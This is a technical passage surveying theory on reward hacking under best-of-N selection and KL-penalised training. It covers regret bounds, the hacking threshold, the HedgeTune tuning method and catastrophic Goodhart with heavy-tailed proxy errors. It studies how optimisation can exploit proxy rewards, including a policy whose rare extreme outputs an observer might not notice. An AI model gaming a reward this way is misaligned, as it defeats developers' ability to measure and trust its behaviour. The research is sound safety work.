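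Regret can also be large when N is small. Huang and colleagues show that with up to about 1/ε samples, some problems have a regret of order 1/N under every selection rule, because the samples contain too little information about where the good outputs are. Since 1/N and ε√N are equal at N = ε^(−2/3), every choice of N has a regret of order ε^(2/3) or worse on some problem.

The difficult problem may differ for each N, so a developer who knows only C and ε can't choose an N that beats this rate in every case. A developer who can measure true rewards on the task at hand might still find an N that works well there. Huang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the fact that N determines both the number of candidates and how strongly selection favours the top scorer. Their pessimistic rule, which controls the strength of selection with a separate parameter, reaches the limit of order ε√C.

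Best-of-N gets closer to the limit if the comparison policy has no very large weights. Let C∞ be its largest normalised weight, which Huang and colleagues call the *uniform coverage* coefficient. For N of at least C∞,

regret ≲ R·exp(−N/C∞) + ε√N

The regret from limited sampling now falls exponentially with N, so a much smaller N is enough. Choosing N = C∞·ln(R/ε) gives a regret of order ε√(C∞·ln(R/ε)), which is again proportional to ε apart from the logarithm. However, C∞ can be far larger than C. Huang and colleagues point out that re-weighting by an exponential of the reward can make C∞ exponentially large while C stays small.

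Tasks with right and wrong answers are a favourable case, because C∞ and C are both 1/p. If ε is 0.01 and the model solves a problem half the time, the recommended N is about 9 and the regret is of order 0.03. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the recommended N is about 4,600 and the regret is of order 0.7. No single N suits both problems. Huang and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to tell where overoptimisation begins for a given prompt.

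### A bound that includes the gain

Neither of these bounds for best-of-N contains the proxy gain, so they don't show how the distribution of proxy scores affects the result. Hsu and colleagues criticise earlier analyses on these grounds. Their Proposition 1 covers any re-weighting rule. Let v be the normalised weights that the rule aims for, and let TV be the total variation distance between this ideal policy and the one that the rule produces with N samples. Then

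regret ≤ 2R·TV + √(C − 1)·(ε + RMS proxy reward) + ε√E[v²] − proxy gain

where "RMS proxy reward" is the root mean square of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The terms have the following meanings:

- 2R·TV is the cost of having only N samples.
- √(C − 1)·(ε + RMS proxy reward) limits how much better the comparison policy can be than the reference policy. It is the same for every selection rule.
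- The last two terms are the ideal policy's distortion cost and proxy gain.

The proof measures gains relative to the reference policy. The comparison policy's advantage over the reference is Cov(v*, true reward), and v* has variance C − 1. The true reward is the proxy reward minus the error, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this advantage to √(C − 1)·(RMS proxy reward + ε). By the same inequality, the ideal policy's true gain is at least its proxy gain minus ε√E[v²]. Replacing the ideal policy with the sampled one lowers the expected true reward by at most R·TV, since the true reward lies between 0 and R. Subtracting the lower bound on the ideal policy's true gain from the upper bound on the comparison policy's advantage, then adding R·TV, proves the proposition with R·TV in place of 2R·TV.

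Hsu and colleagues take the steps in a different order. They switch to the sampled policy while still working with proxy rewards, then use the ideal policy's distortion to bound the sampled policy's errors. Their proof doesn't justify this last step, but their result still holds because the order above avoids it.

Proposition 1 gives a weak guarantee. With C = 10, ε = 0.1 and a uniform proxy score, the RMS proxy reward is 0.577, and the term for the comparison policy's advantage is 3 × 0.677, or about 2.03. This is twice the full range of the reward, while the actual advantage in the running example is 0.45. Using the standard deviation of the proxy reward instead of its RMS value is equally valid and lowers the term to 1.17, which is still more than the reward's full range. Even with a perfect proxy and unlimited samples, the original bound for best-of-N would be at least 1.23.

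For the running example, we can compare the actual regret with both bounds. The column for Huang and colleagues gives their bound with all its constants. The column for Hsu and colleagues uses the exact weights of best-of-N, so its sampling term is zero.

| N | Bound of Huang and colleagues | Bound of Hsu and colleagues | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.88 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 1.88 | 0.15 |
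| 128 | 1.81 | 2.34 | 0.67 |

Every bound in the table is above 1, so none of them guarantees anything. The changes between rows are more informative. From N = 16 to N = 128, the actual regret rises by 0.52, and the two bounds rise by 0.53 and 0.46. This agreement depends on where the errors are. With a constant error of 0.1, both bounds would rise just as much, but the actual regret would fall.

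### The reduced bound

Because the comparison policy's advantage is the same for every rule, Hsu and colleagues drop it and compare rules by the remaining terms. With R = 1 and unnormalised weights w, these are at most

2·exp(−N·E[w]/max w) + ε·√E[w²]/E[w] − proxy gain

This is how they formally state the trade-off between gain and distortion, and they use it to study how the shape of the reward distribution affects the choice between cautious and aggressive selection.

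The sampling term assumes rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with probability w/max w and returns the first one accepted. On average, it accepts a fraction E[w]/max w of candidates, so the probability of rejecting all N falls exponentially with N. If the largest normalised weight is 10, the term is 0.74 at N = 10 and 0.013 at N = 50.

However, soft best-of-N and the algorithm that Hsu and colleagues propose draw N candidates and pick one with probability proportional to its weight, which can leave an error that shrinks only as 1/N. Suppose that half of the outputs have weight 1 and half have weight 2. The ideal policy returns an output of weight 2 with probability 0.667, but picking by weight from ten candidates does so with probability 0.651. The total variation distance is 0.015, which adds 0.031 to the bound in Proposition 1, while the exponential formula gives 0.001. The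 reduced bound therefore understates the sampling error of these rules when N is large.

Hard selection causes another difficulty. Hsu and colleagues treat best-of-N as the zero-temperature limit of soft best-of-N. With continuous scores, both the largest normalised weight and the distortion grow without bound in that limit, even though the distortion of best-of-4 is only 1.5. The exact weights of best-of-N, used in the table above, avoid this problem.

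The distortion term could also be smaller, since the tighter covariance limit allows √(E[v²] − 1) in place of √E[v²]. At N = 4 and ε = 0.1, this lowers the term from 0.151 to 0.113.

The choice matters most when selection is weak. Selection between two samples can lose up to 0.058 to errors of this size, yet the original term rises by only 0.015, from 0.1 with no selection (where every v is 1) to 0.115 for best-of-2. The original term is a valid upper limit for each rule separately, but the difference between the two limits doesn't bound how much worse one rule can be than the other.

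Both analyses describe the proxy's errors only by their mean square, so their bounds must cover the worst arrangement of those errors. The errors of real reward models can be much less harmful. Huang and colleagues examined one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, using answers from Google's Gemma-2-2B model and scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. The highest-scoring correct answer scored above every incorrect one, so best-of-N would return a correct answer once N was large enough. They accept that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

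### What smoothing changes

Aminian and colleagues, who presented their analysis at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, compare soft best-of-N with a policy that always returns a truly best output. Their bound uses two coverage coefficients. C_true is 1 divided by the reference probability of the truly best outputs, and C_proxy is 1 divided by the reference probability of the outputs with the highest proxy reward. For soft best-of-N with temperature λ, Aminian and colleagues prove that

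regret ≤ e(λ)·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + R·√(2·ln(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N)) + λ·ln C_true

Here e(λ) is the square root of their adjustable error measure with β = 1/λ, so it rises from about ε towards the largest error as the temperature falls. The bound relates the selection rule's temperature to the influence of rare errors, which the analysis by Huang and colleagues doesn't do.

The last term bounds the regret due to smoothing. Even with a perfect proxy and unlimited samples, soft best-of-N sometimes returns an output that isn't the best, which adds at most λ·ln C_true to the regret. The middle term is the regret due to limited sampling, and it falls roughly as 1/√N once N is well above C_proxy. Best-of-N corresponds to λ = 0, so its smoothing term is zero, but the largest error then determines its error term.

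The error term doesn't grow with N, unlike the ε√N in the bound of Huang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the distortion levels off here, as it does with a pass-or-fail test suite. Once best-of-N almost always returns the answer the proxy scores highest, E[v²] levels off at C_proxy. This limit is useful only if that answer is fairly common. If a language model writes it once in a billion attempts, √C_proxy is above 31,000.

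To test the bound, we can approximate the running example with 100 equally likely outputs whose proxy rewards are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The proxy reward equals the true reward for every output except the top one, which has a true reward of 0. Both coverage coefficients are 100, the RMS error is 0.1 and the largest error is 1. The following values assume unlimited samples.

| Rule | Error term | Price of smoothing | Bound | Actual regret |
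|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 0.35 |

A temperature of about 0.5 gives the lowest bound in this example. Both bounds are far above the maximum regret of 1, but they rank the two rules correctly.

With unlimited samples, soft best-of-N has the lower bound whenever

λ·ln C_true < (largest error − e(λ))·(√C_proxy + √C_true)

The left-hand side is how much smoothing adds to the bound, and the right-hand side is how much it reduces the error term. If the proxy is perfect, the right-hand side is zero and best-of-N has the lower bound. If the proxy has rare, large errors, e(λ) can be well below the largest error, and some smoothing is worthwhile. To set λ this way, a developer would need to know C_true and the size of the largest error, but can't get either from the proxy scores.

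## When does the distortion cost exceed the gain?

The distortion cost can exceed the gain on one more draw, so that the true reward starts to fall, or in total, so that selection leaves the outputs worse than they were. Khalaf and colleagues use the first sense. They call the point beyond which the true reward falls, while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising, the *hacking threshold*. Laidlaw and colleagues use the second sense. They count only cases where the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from as reward hacking, because a developer could always have kept the original policy. In the running example, the true reward starts to fall long before it drops below its starting level.

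### The running example, solved

The true reward is u below 0.99 and zero above it, so averaging it with the best-of-N weights gives

expected true reward = ∫₀^0.99 u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1)

The expected proxy reward is N/(N+1), and the fraction of it that is real is 0.99^(N+1). The true reward, which is their product, starts at 0.490 for N = 1 and peaks at 0.814 for N = 9 and N = 10, which tie exactly. It drops below its starting value at N = 69.

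Now let a fraction q of outputs at the top be worthless, instead of 1%. The true reward at N, divided by the true reward at N − 1, is

(1 − q) · N²/(N² − 1)

This ratio is above 1 as long as N is below 1/√q, so the best N is the largest whole number that doesn't exceed 1/√q. The Nth draw adds 1/(N(N+1)), or roughly 1/N², to the expected proxy reward. It also adds about q to the probability of returning a worthless output when N is well below 1/q. The square root appears because these two amounts are equal near N = 1/√q.

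| Share of worthless outputs, q | Best N | True reward at best N | First N below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99 or 100 | 0.98 | 6,931 |

For rare faults, the break-even N in the last column is close to 0.69/q. At that N, best-of-N returns a worthless output about half the time and a nearly perfect one otherwise, which is no better on average than a random draw. Making the fault a hundred times rarer multiplies the best N by only ten, but multiplies the break-even N by a hundred.

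The peak is fairly flat. With q = 1%, doubling N from 10 to 20 lowers the true reward from 0.81 to 0.77. Milder faults raise the best N, which would be 21 if the top 1% of outputs were overrated by 0.25 instead of by their whole score.

### What can be guaranteed without knowing where the errors are

A developer who knew q and knew that the faults were all at the top could use the rule above. Suppose instead that the developer knows only that the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is almost exactly its value in the running example. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit on the loss then gives

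true gain ≥ (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) − 0.1·(N − 1)/√(2N − 1)

The right-hand side peaks at 0.209 for N = 7 and is negative from N = 48. The recommended N is lower than both the best N in the running example and the 22 that the simplified regret formula gives for C = 10. The gap widens with smaller errors. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the guarantee peaks at N = 41, while the running example with the same error size (q = 0.01%) does best at about N = 100.

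The guarantee is pessimistic because no single proxy has the worst-case error at every N. To see by how much, we can fix the error that is worst for best-of-M, which is proportional to M·u^(M−1) minus its average, and then run best-of-N on it for other values of N. The cost is

0.1·(N − 1)·√(2M − 1) / (N + M − 1)

and the following table gives the resulting true gains.

| N | Running example | Problem that is worst at N = 7 | Problem that is worst at N = 48 | Guarantee |
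|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| 7 | 0.317 | 0.209 | 0.267 | 0.209 |
| 16 | 0.303 | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.172 |
| 48 | 0.109 | 0.166 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| 69 | −0.002 | 0.159 | −0.086 | −0.095 |

For each fixed problem, the gain equals the guaranteed minimum at one N and exceeds it at every other N. In the problem that is worst at N = 7, for example, the gain never becomes negative, however large N is. A negative guarantee at N = 48 therefore means only that some proxy error of this size would cause a loss at that N.

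### When the first step is safe

The smallest step is from one draw to two. Best-of-2 has the weight 2u, which is linear in the quantile, so moving from N = 1 to N = 2 changes the expected true reward by exactly

2·Cov(true reward, proxy quantile)

With a uniform score, the quantile is the score itself, and the true reward is the score minus the error. The covariance is then the variance of the proxy minus the covariance of proxy and error, which is at least

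sd(proxy) · (sd(proxy) − sd(error))

The first step is safe if the proxy score has a larger standard deviation under the reference policy than its error does. If the error's standard deviation is larger, the error could grow faster than the score, and the true reward would then fall as the score rises. A score distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.289, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 is well below this limit.

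A proxy with no guaranteed gain at N = 2 has none at any larger N. Dividing the guaranteed gain by N − 1 shows that it is positive only if the error's standard deviation is below √(2N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.289 at N = 2 and falls as N increases.

Failing the condition doesn't mean that the first step does harm. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The error has the smaller spread exactly when

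ρ > sd(true reward) / (2·sd(proxy))

If the two rewards have equal spreads, the spread condition requires a correlation above 0.5. Yet for a uniform score, best-of-2 raises the true reward whenever the correlation is positive. The spread condition also depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant would make it hold for any positive correlation without changing the ranking.

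*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* contains a bound that uses the correlation and is exact for this first step. Let G be the proxy gain in standard deviations of the proxy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence of the selection rule. In standard deviations of the true reward,

true gain ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

The weights can be split into a part that is linear in the proxy score and a remainder. The linear part turns a proxy gain of G into a true gain of exactly ρG. The remainder has variance χ² − G², and errors can push the true gain below ρG only through it. Best-of-2 on a uniform score has no remainder, so with the running example's correlation of 0.94, the bound equals the actual gain of 0.157 at N = 2. The bound is 0.25 at N = 7 and stays positive up to N = 49, while the actual gain stays positive up to N = 68.

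A correlation between the proxy and the true reward helps selection only if it comes from outputs that selection can choose between. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but their lower bound is never positive. When the correlation is 0.5 or less, at least half of the proxy's variance in their construction comes from a situation where the policy has no choice. Similarly, a reward model may score answers to easy prompts high and answers to hard prompts low. This can produce a high correlation across a dataset, but best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt.

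### The theorem on the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues ask what shapes the true-reward curve can take as selection gets stronger. Their theorem, which they call the inevitability of reward hacking, makes two assumptions about the selection rule:

- Strengthening selection multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises with its score. For best-of-N, going from N₁ to N₂ draws multiplies it by (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁).
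- The rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes with the strength of selection also rises with the score. For best-of-N, with N treated as continuous, this rate is 1/N + ln u.

By the theorem, if the true reward is bounded, its expected value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Only the four shapes described earlier are therefore possible.

The proof starts from the slope of the curve, which for best-of-N is the average of true reward × (1/N + ln u) over the selected outputs. The term in brackets is negative for outputs with u below exp(−1/N), which is 0.905 at N = 10, and positive for those above. Outputs below this threshold lose probability as N grows. Adding a constant to the true reward makes it non-negative without changing the shape of the curve, so the product also changes sign only once along the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues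 then apply a theorem by Samuel Karlin that averaging a function over such a family of distributions can't create new sign changes as the parameter varies.

This last step has a gap. Karlin's theorem is about a fixed function, but the bracket changes with N. The conclusion is in fact too strong for arbitrary true rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 0th and 50th percentiles of the proxy and between the 90th and 99th, and zero elsewhere. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then 0.5^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N:

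| N | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The curve falls, rises and falls again, although best-of-N satisfies both assumptions.

An extra assumption repairs the result. Let g(u) be the average true reward of the outputs at quantile u. Integrating by parts gives the effect of one more draw:

change from N to N + 1 = ∫₀¹ g′(u)·(1 − u)·u^N du

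where a sudden drop in g counts as a very steep slope. Suppose that g rises up to some quantile a and falls after it. Dividing the integral by a^N doesn't affect its sign and replaces u^N with (u/a)^N. As N grows, this factor shrinks for outputs below a, where g′ is positive, and grows for outputs above a, where g′ is negative. Once an extra draw does harm, every later draw does too. In general, the true-reward curve turns at most as often as g does, because g′(u)·(1 − u) doesn't depend on N and Karlin's theorem now applies. The running example has a single turn, at u = 0.99.

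Khalaf and colleagues also give a test for telling the four shapes apart, based on the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest scores. If the true reward rises at both ends, the test predicts steady improvement. A small change to the running example shows how this can fail. If the true reward of the top 1% climbs from 0 to 0.01 instead of staying at zero, the slope is positive at both ends, but the true reward of best-of-N still rises to 0.81 and then falls to about 0.01 as N grows.

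The slope of true reward at low proxy scores is also a poor guide to the effect of the first few draws. Wahi computes best-of-N exactly for a model with five possible outputs and two different proxies. In order of rising proxy score, the true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 under the first proxy and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0 under the second, so both rise and then fall. With the first proxy, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at N = 8, then falls towards 0.1. With the second, it falls from the first extra draw, because the model produces the top-scoring output, which has a true reward of 0, half the time.

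"Inevitable" therefore means that best-of-N will lower the true reward once N is large enough, if the average true reward falls as the score rises near the very top of the ranking. The theorem doesn't imply that every imperfect proxy has such a region, and it allows for the true reward to improve steadily. It also doesn't specify how large N must be. With one worthless output in a million, the rule above puts the best N at 1,000 and the break-even point at nearly 700,000 draws.

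Skalse and others, cited by Laidlaw and colleagues, set a stricter standard in earlier work. They call a proxy unhackable only if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and they found that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies. Their definition covers every possible change of policy, but best-of-N follows a single path from the reference policy, and many imperfect proxies are harmless along that path.

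### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

If the curve has a single peak, a search for the point where its slope is zero will find the best N. Khalaf and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It starts from a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, and replaces the proxy scores with their quantiles. For best-of-N it then looks for the N that solves

∫₀¹ g(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

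The algorithm approximates the integral with a sum over the scored outputs, finds the solution by a standard method such as bisection, and rounds it to a whole number. In the running example the solution is 9.49, which rounds to 9, one of the two best values.

Khalaf and colleagues test HedgeTune on a smoother example, in which the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and declines gradually above the 92nd percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)). It rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 and N = 13, then returns to its starting value at N = 156. HedgeTune in effect solves N² = 156, which gives N of about 12.5.

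For soft best-of-N, the algorithm keeps N fixed and searches for the temperature at which the true reward and proxy quantile of the candidate the soft rule would pick have zero covariance, on average over sets of N candidates. At that temperature, a slightly stronger preference for high proxy scores neither raises nor lowers the expected true reward. Khalaf and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-N, so there may be several such temperatures, and that the search is less numerically stable.

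The main obstacle is that HedgeTune needs true scores. It doesn't need the model's probabilities, and Khalaf and colleagues describe the scoring as a one-time calibration. They suggest getting the true scores from a language-model judge or a reward model that takes more compute to run. The judge is also a proxy, so the resulting N is best for the judge's score. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, but didn't train a policy on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

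The calibration set must also include faulty outputs. If 100 scored outputs from the running example include none, the true reward appears to rise without end, and HedgeTune finds no threshold. With 1,000 scored outputs, about ten would be faulty, give or take three. The estimated best N would then usually lie between 8 and 12, and any choice in that range loses less than 0.005 of true reward. Collecting enough outputs to include the fault is harder than measuring it accurately, and the number required grows in proportion to 1/q.

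A threshold is also specific to one prompt and one definition of quality. If a developer chooses N by pooling outputs from many prompts, it will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) applies soft best-of-N to robot-control models, choosing among 75 candidates with a verifier that scores both safety and progress on the task. Across 60 cases, no single temperature was best on both performance measures for every type of verifier error.

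### Proxies that never reverse

Best-of-N is safe at every N if the average true reward g never falls as the score rises. Pass-or-fail tests are the simplest case because they give only two scores, so further draws help as long as passing outputs are better on average than failing ones. Even a test suite that accepts many wrong patches meets this condition if the patches it rejects are wrong more often.

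Independent Gaussian errors are another case, whether or not the two variances are equal as in the earlier example. For an output whose score is x above the average, the expected true reward is above its own average by

x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

The true gain is ρ² times the proxy gain, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Because this fraction is the same at every score, the result holds for every N and for any other rule that selects by score. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, one fifth of the proxy gain is real. Best-of-1,024 then still raises the true reward by 1.45 of its own standard deviations, compared with 3.25 for a perfect proxy.

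The worst-case guarantee is very loose here. When value and noise have equal variances, the correlation between proxy and value is 0.71. At N = 16, the bound based on this correlation allows a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, but the actual result is a gain of 1.25. The worst case and the actual case have the same correlation and weights, and differ only in how the errors are arranged.

The reversal can be absent even when the share varies. If the noise is independent of the true reward and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and uniform noise, a higher score is always evidence of a higher true reward. Heavy-tailed errors violate this condition and can make the highest scores a sign of error instead of high true reward.

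### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors under *policy gradient* into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Policy gradient is the usual way of training a language model on a reward, and it raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. Part of the classification depends on how training behaves over time. The proofs use a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients.

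Errors in the scores of low-ranked outputs usually do little harm under either policy gradient or best-of-N. Under policy gradient, an output whose proxy reward is below the initial average generally gains no probability, so the exact size of the error matters little. The effect is stronger under best-of-N. At N = 16, it returns an output from the bottom half of the proxy ranking about once in 65,000 attempts, so shuffling the scores within that half changes almost nothing. The exception under both methods is an excellent output with a low score, which they would miss.

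Errors on improbable outputs are the other benign kind, but under best-of-N they are benign only when N is small. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that are rare enough at the start of training, training on either produces nearly the same policy. The maximum initial probability allowed for these outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In best-of-N, the two rewards can select different outputs from the same samples only if at least one sample is an affected output. The probability of this is at most N·q, where q is the probability that a single sample is affected. Errors on 1% of outputs are therefore nearly harmless at N = 2 but can change almost every choice at N = 500.

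The beneficial errors are specific to training. In the simplest version of the model, an output's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the average reward is 0.2. The probability of a mediocre output with probability 0.1 and reward 0.5 then grows at a rate of 0.03, while that of an excellent output with probability 0.001 and reward 1 grows at 0.0008. Training can concentrate on the mediocre output and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score prevents this stall, so the true reward rises faster than it would if training optimised the true reward directly.

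Best-of-N avoids this problem because it compares complete samples and picks an excellent output whenever one is among them. Selecting by the true reward returns the best of the N samples, so no proxy can beat it at the same N. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. But in best-of-N the same reward is harmless as long as fully correct answers score higher, since a partly correct answer is then selected only when none of the N samples is fully correct.

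## Does the tail of the reward decide how hard to optimise?

The tail of a distribution contains its extreme values. Two groups of researchers argue that the tail determines how strongly to select. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, make this argument about the proxy's errors, while Hsu and colleagues make it about the proxy's scores. Both recommend caution when the tail is heavy, but they define "heavy" differently.

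### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

Kwa and colleagues take their definition of "heavy-tailed" from probability theory. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws meet this definition, but Gaussian and exponential distributions don't. No bounded quantity can meet it, because the probability of exceeding the maximum is zero. A language model with a limited output length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a score heavy-tailed in practice if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

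Hsu and colleagues rescale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1 and look at the gap between each score and the maximum. They assume that

P(1 − proxy reward ≤ g) = g^(1/κ)

so the gap follows a Beta(1/κ, 1) distribution. They call κ the tail index, and call the tail heavy when κ is large.

| κ | Average score | Share of outputs scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 in 10 billion |
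| 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 79% |

A heavy tail in this sense means that many outputs score close to the maximum. The term fits the reciprocal of the gap between a score and the maximum. This reciprocal exceeds z with probability z^(−1/κ), a power law whose tail is heavier for larger κ. The scores themselves are bounded, so they are light-tailed for every κ by the definition of Kwa and colleagues.

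### Why heavy-tailed errors waste strong selection

Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and we keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. An output can exceed it because of its true reward, its error, or a combination of the two. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the first post in the Alignment Forum series behind the paper, explains how the tails of their distributions determine which of these is most common.

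Suppose a proxy score of 6 is the sum of true value and error. If both parts have standard Gaussian distributions, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as 6 and 0, so high scores usually contain some of each. If both have the heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|x|), 6 and 0 is 2.8 times as likely as the even split, and at a total of 100, a single large part is 63 times as likely as an even split. Nearly all of a high score then comes from one part, and if the error has the heavier tail, that part is almost always the error.

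The following table shows the effect for a true reward that is uniform on [0,1]. We calculated it for three independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that the power-law error exceeds x falls as 1/x³ for large x.

| Outputs kept | Gaussian error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
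| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The entries are average true rewards. A developer who keeps the top 10% would see almost no difference between the three proxies. With stricter selection, the average true reward rises further under Gaussian error but loses most of its earlier gain under power-law error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) solves the case in the exponential column exactly. An exponential error is memoryless, so if it exceeds some value, the excess has the same distribution as the original error. Raising the threshold above 1 therefore doesn't change the true reward of the outputs that pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation is useless, as it is here, and strong when it does harm. They find a strong effect when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true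 reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove two general results about the average true reward among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, assuming the error is independent of the true reward. If the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavier than that of the true reward by a factor of more than t, this average returns to its starting value as t grows. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

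The proof of the first result considers the ways in which the total can exceed t:

- The true reward is very low, and an even larger error makes up for it. Both events are rare.
- The true reward is moderate, and the error supplies nearly all of t. The error's tail is so flat here that a slightly better output has almost no advantage.
- Both parts are sizeable. This is unlikely for the same reason as the even split above.
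- The true reward is close to t by itself. This is much rarer than an error of that size.

The moderate case dominates, so the selected outputs have the same average true reward as random ones.

These results carry over to best-of-N, which is a mixture of threshold rules. Returning the best of N outputs is equivalent to drawing a random quantile as the threshold, with an average of (N − 1)/(N + 1), and then returning a random output above it. As N grows, nearly all of these thresholds move towards the top of the ranking.

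Kwa and colleagues call the return to the starting value *catastrophic Goodhart*. A commenter on the forum post objected that an outcome no worse than the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one. The regret can still be large, since a developer who had stopped at the top 10% in the table would have kept a true reward of 0.91.

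### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because a policy can then have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

The construction picks a high proxy-reward threshold t and raises the total probability of outputs above it to c/t, for a constant c. Each of these outputs has a proxy reward of at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the reference probability of exceeding t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

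For example, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and that c is 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Distortion √E[v²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

If the probability fell as exp(−t) instead, the same construction would have a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

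The distortion moves in the opposite direction to the KL divergence. The error in this example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, any policy that raises the average error by 15 has a distortion of at least 17. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits the damage where a KL penalty fails, provided that the error's variance is finite.

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small. This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality given earlier, which needs E[exp(tX)] to be finite for some positive t. Combining the two facts, Kwa and colleagues conclude that policies exist with unlimited proxy reward and no more true reward than the reference policy. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference policy but very rarely produces an output with enormous proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*,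 a later post in the series, points out that someone watching only its outputs might not notice the difference.

Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is less likely to find such a policy than to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might allow the true reward to rise. They expect problems if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because once the average proxy reward is very large, a policy gains more by making its rare extreme outputs more extreme than by keeping its usual outputs good.

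They also suggest bounding the reward, although this has a drawback if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. If a developer clips a trading agent's rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one, or to prefer an enormous gain to a large one. The later post also suggests capping how much more likely any action can become. Best-of-N has such a cap, since no weight exceeds N, and the policies in the table need weights of ten million and ten trillion.

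For light-tailed, independent errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy under a KL penalty has unlimited true reward as the penalty β goes to zero, if the true reward itself has no upper limit. There is a short way to see this. The optimal weights are proportional to

exp(proxy reward / β) = exp(true reward / β) · exp(error / β)

If the error is independent of the true reward, its factor cancels in the average true reward, so the average is the same as with a perfect proxy at the same β. The error's only effect is to increase the KL divergence. This requires the average of exp(proxy reward / β) to be finite. For an exponential tail, that average becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

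### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of a person rating research proposals. The ratings may be a good guide to ordinary proposals but fail completely on one written to manipulate the rater. Independent noise is a poor model of that failure.

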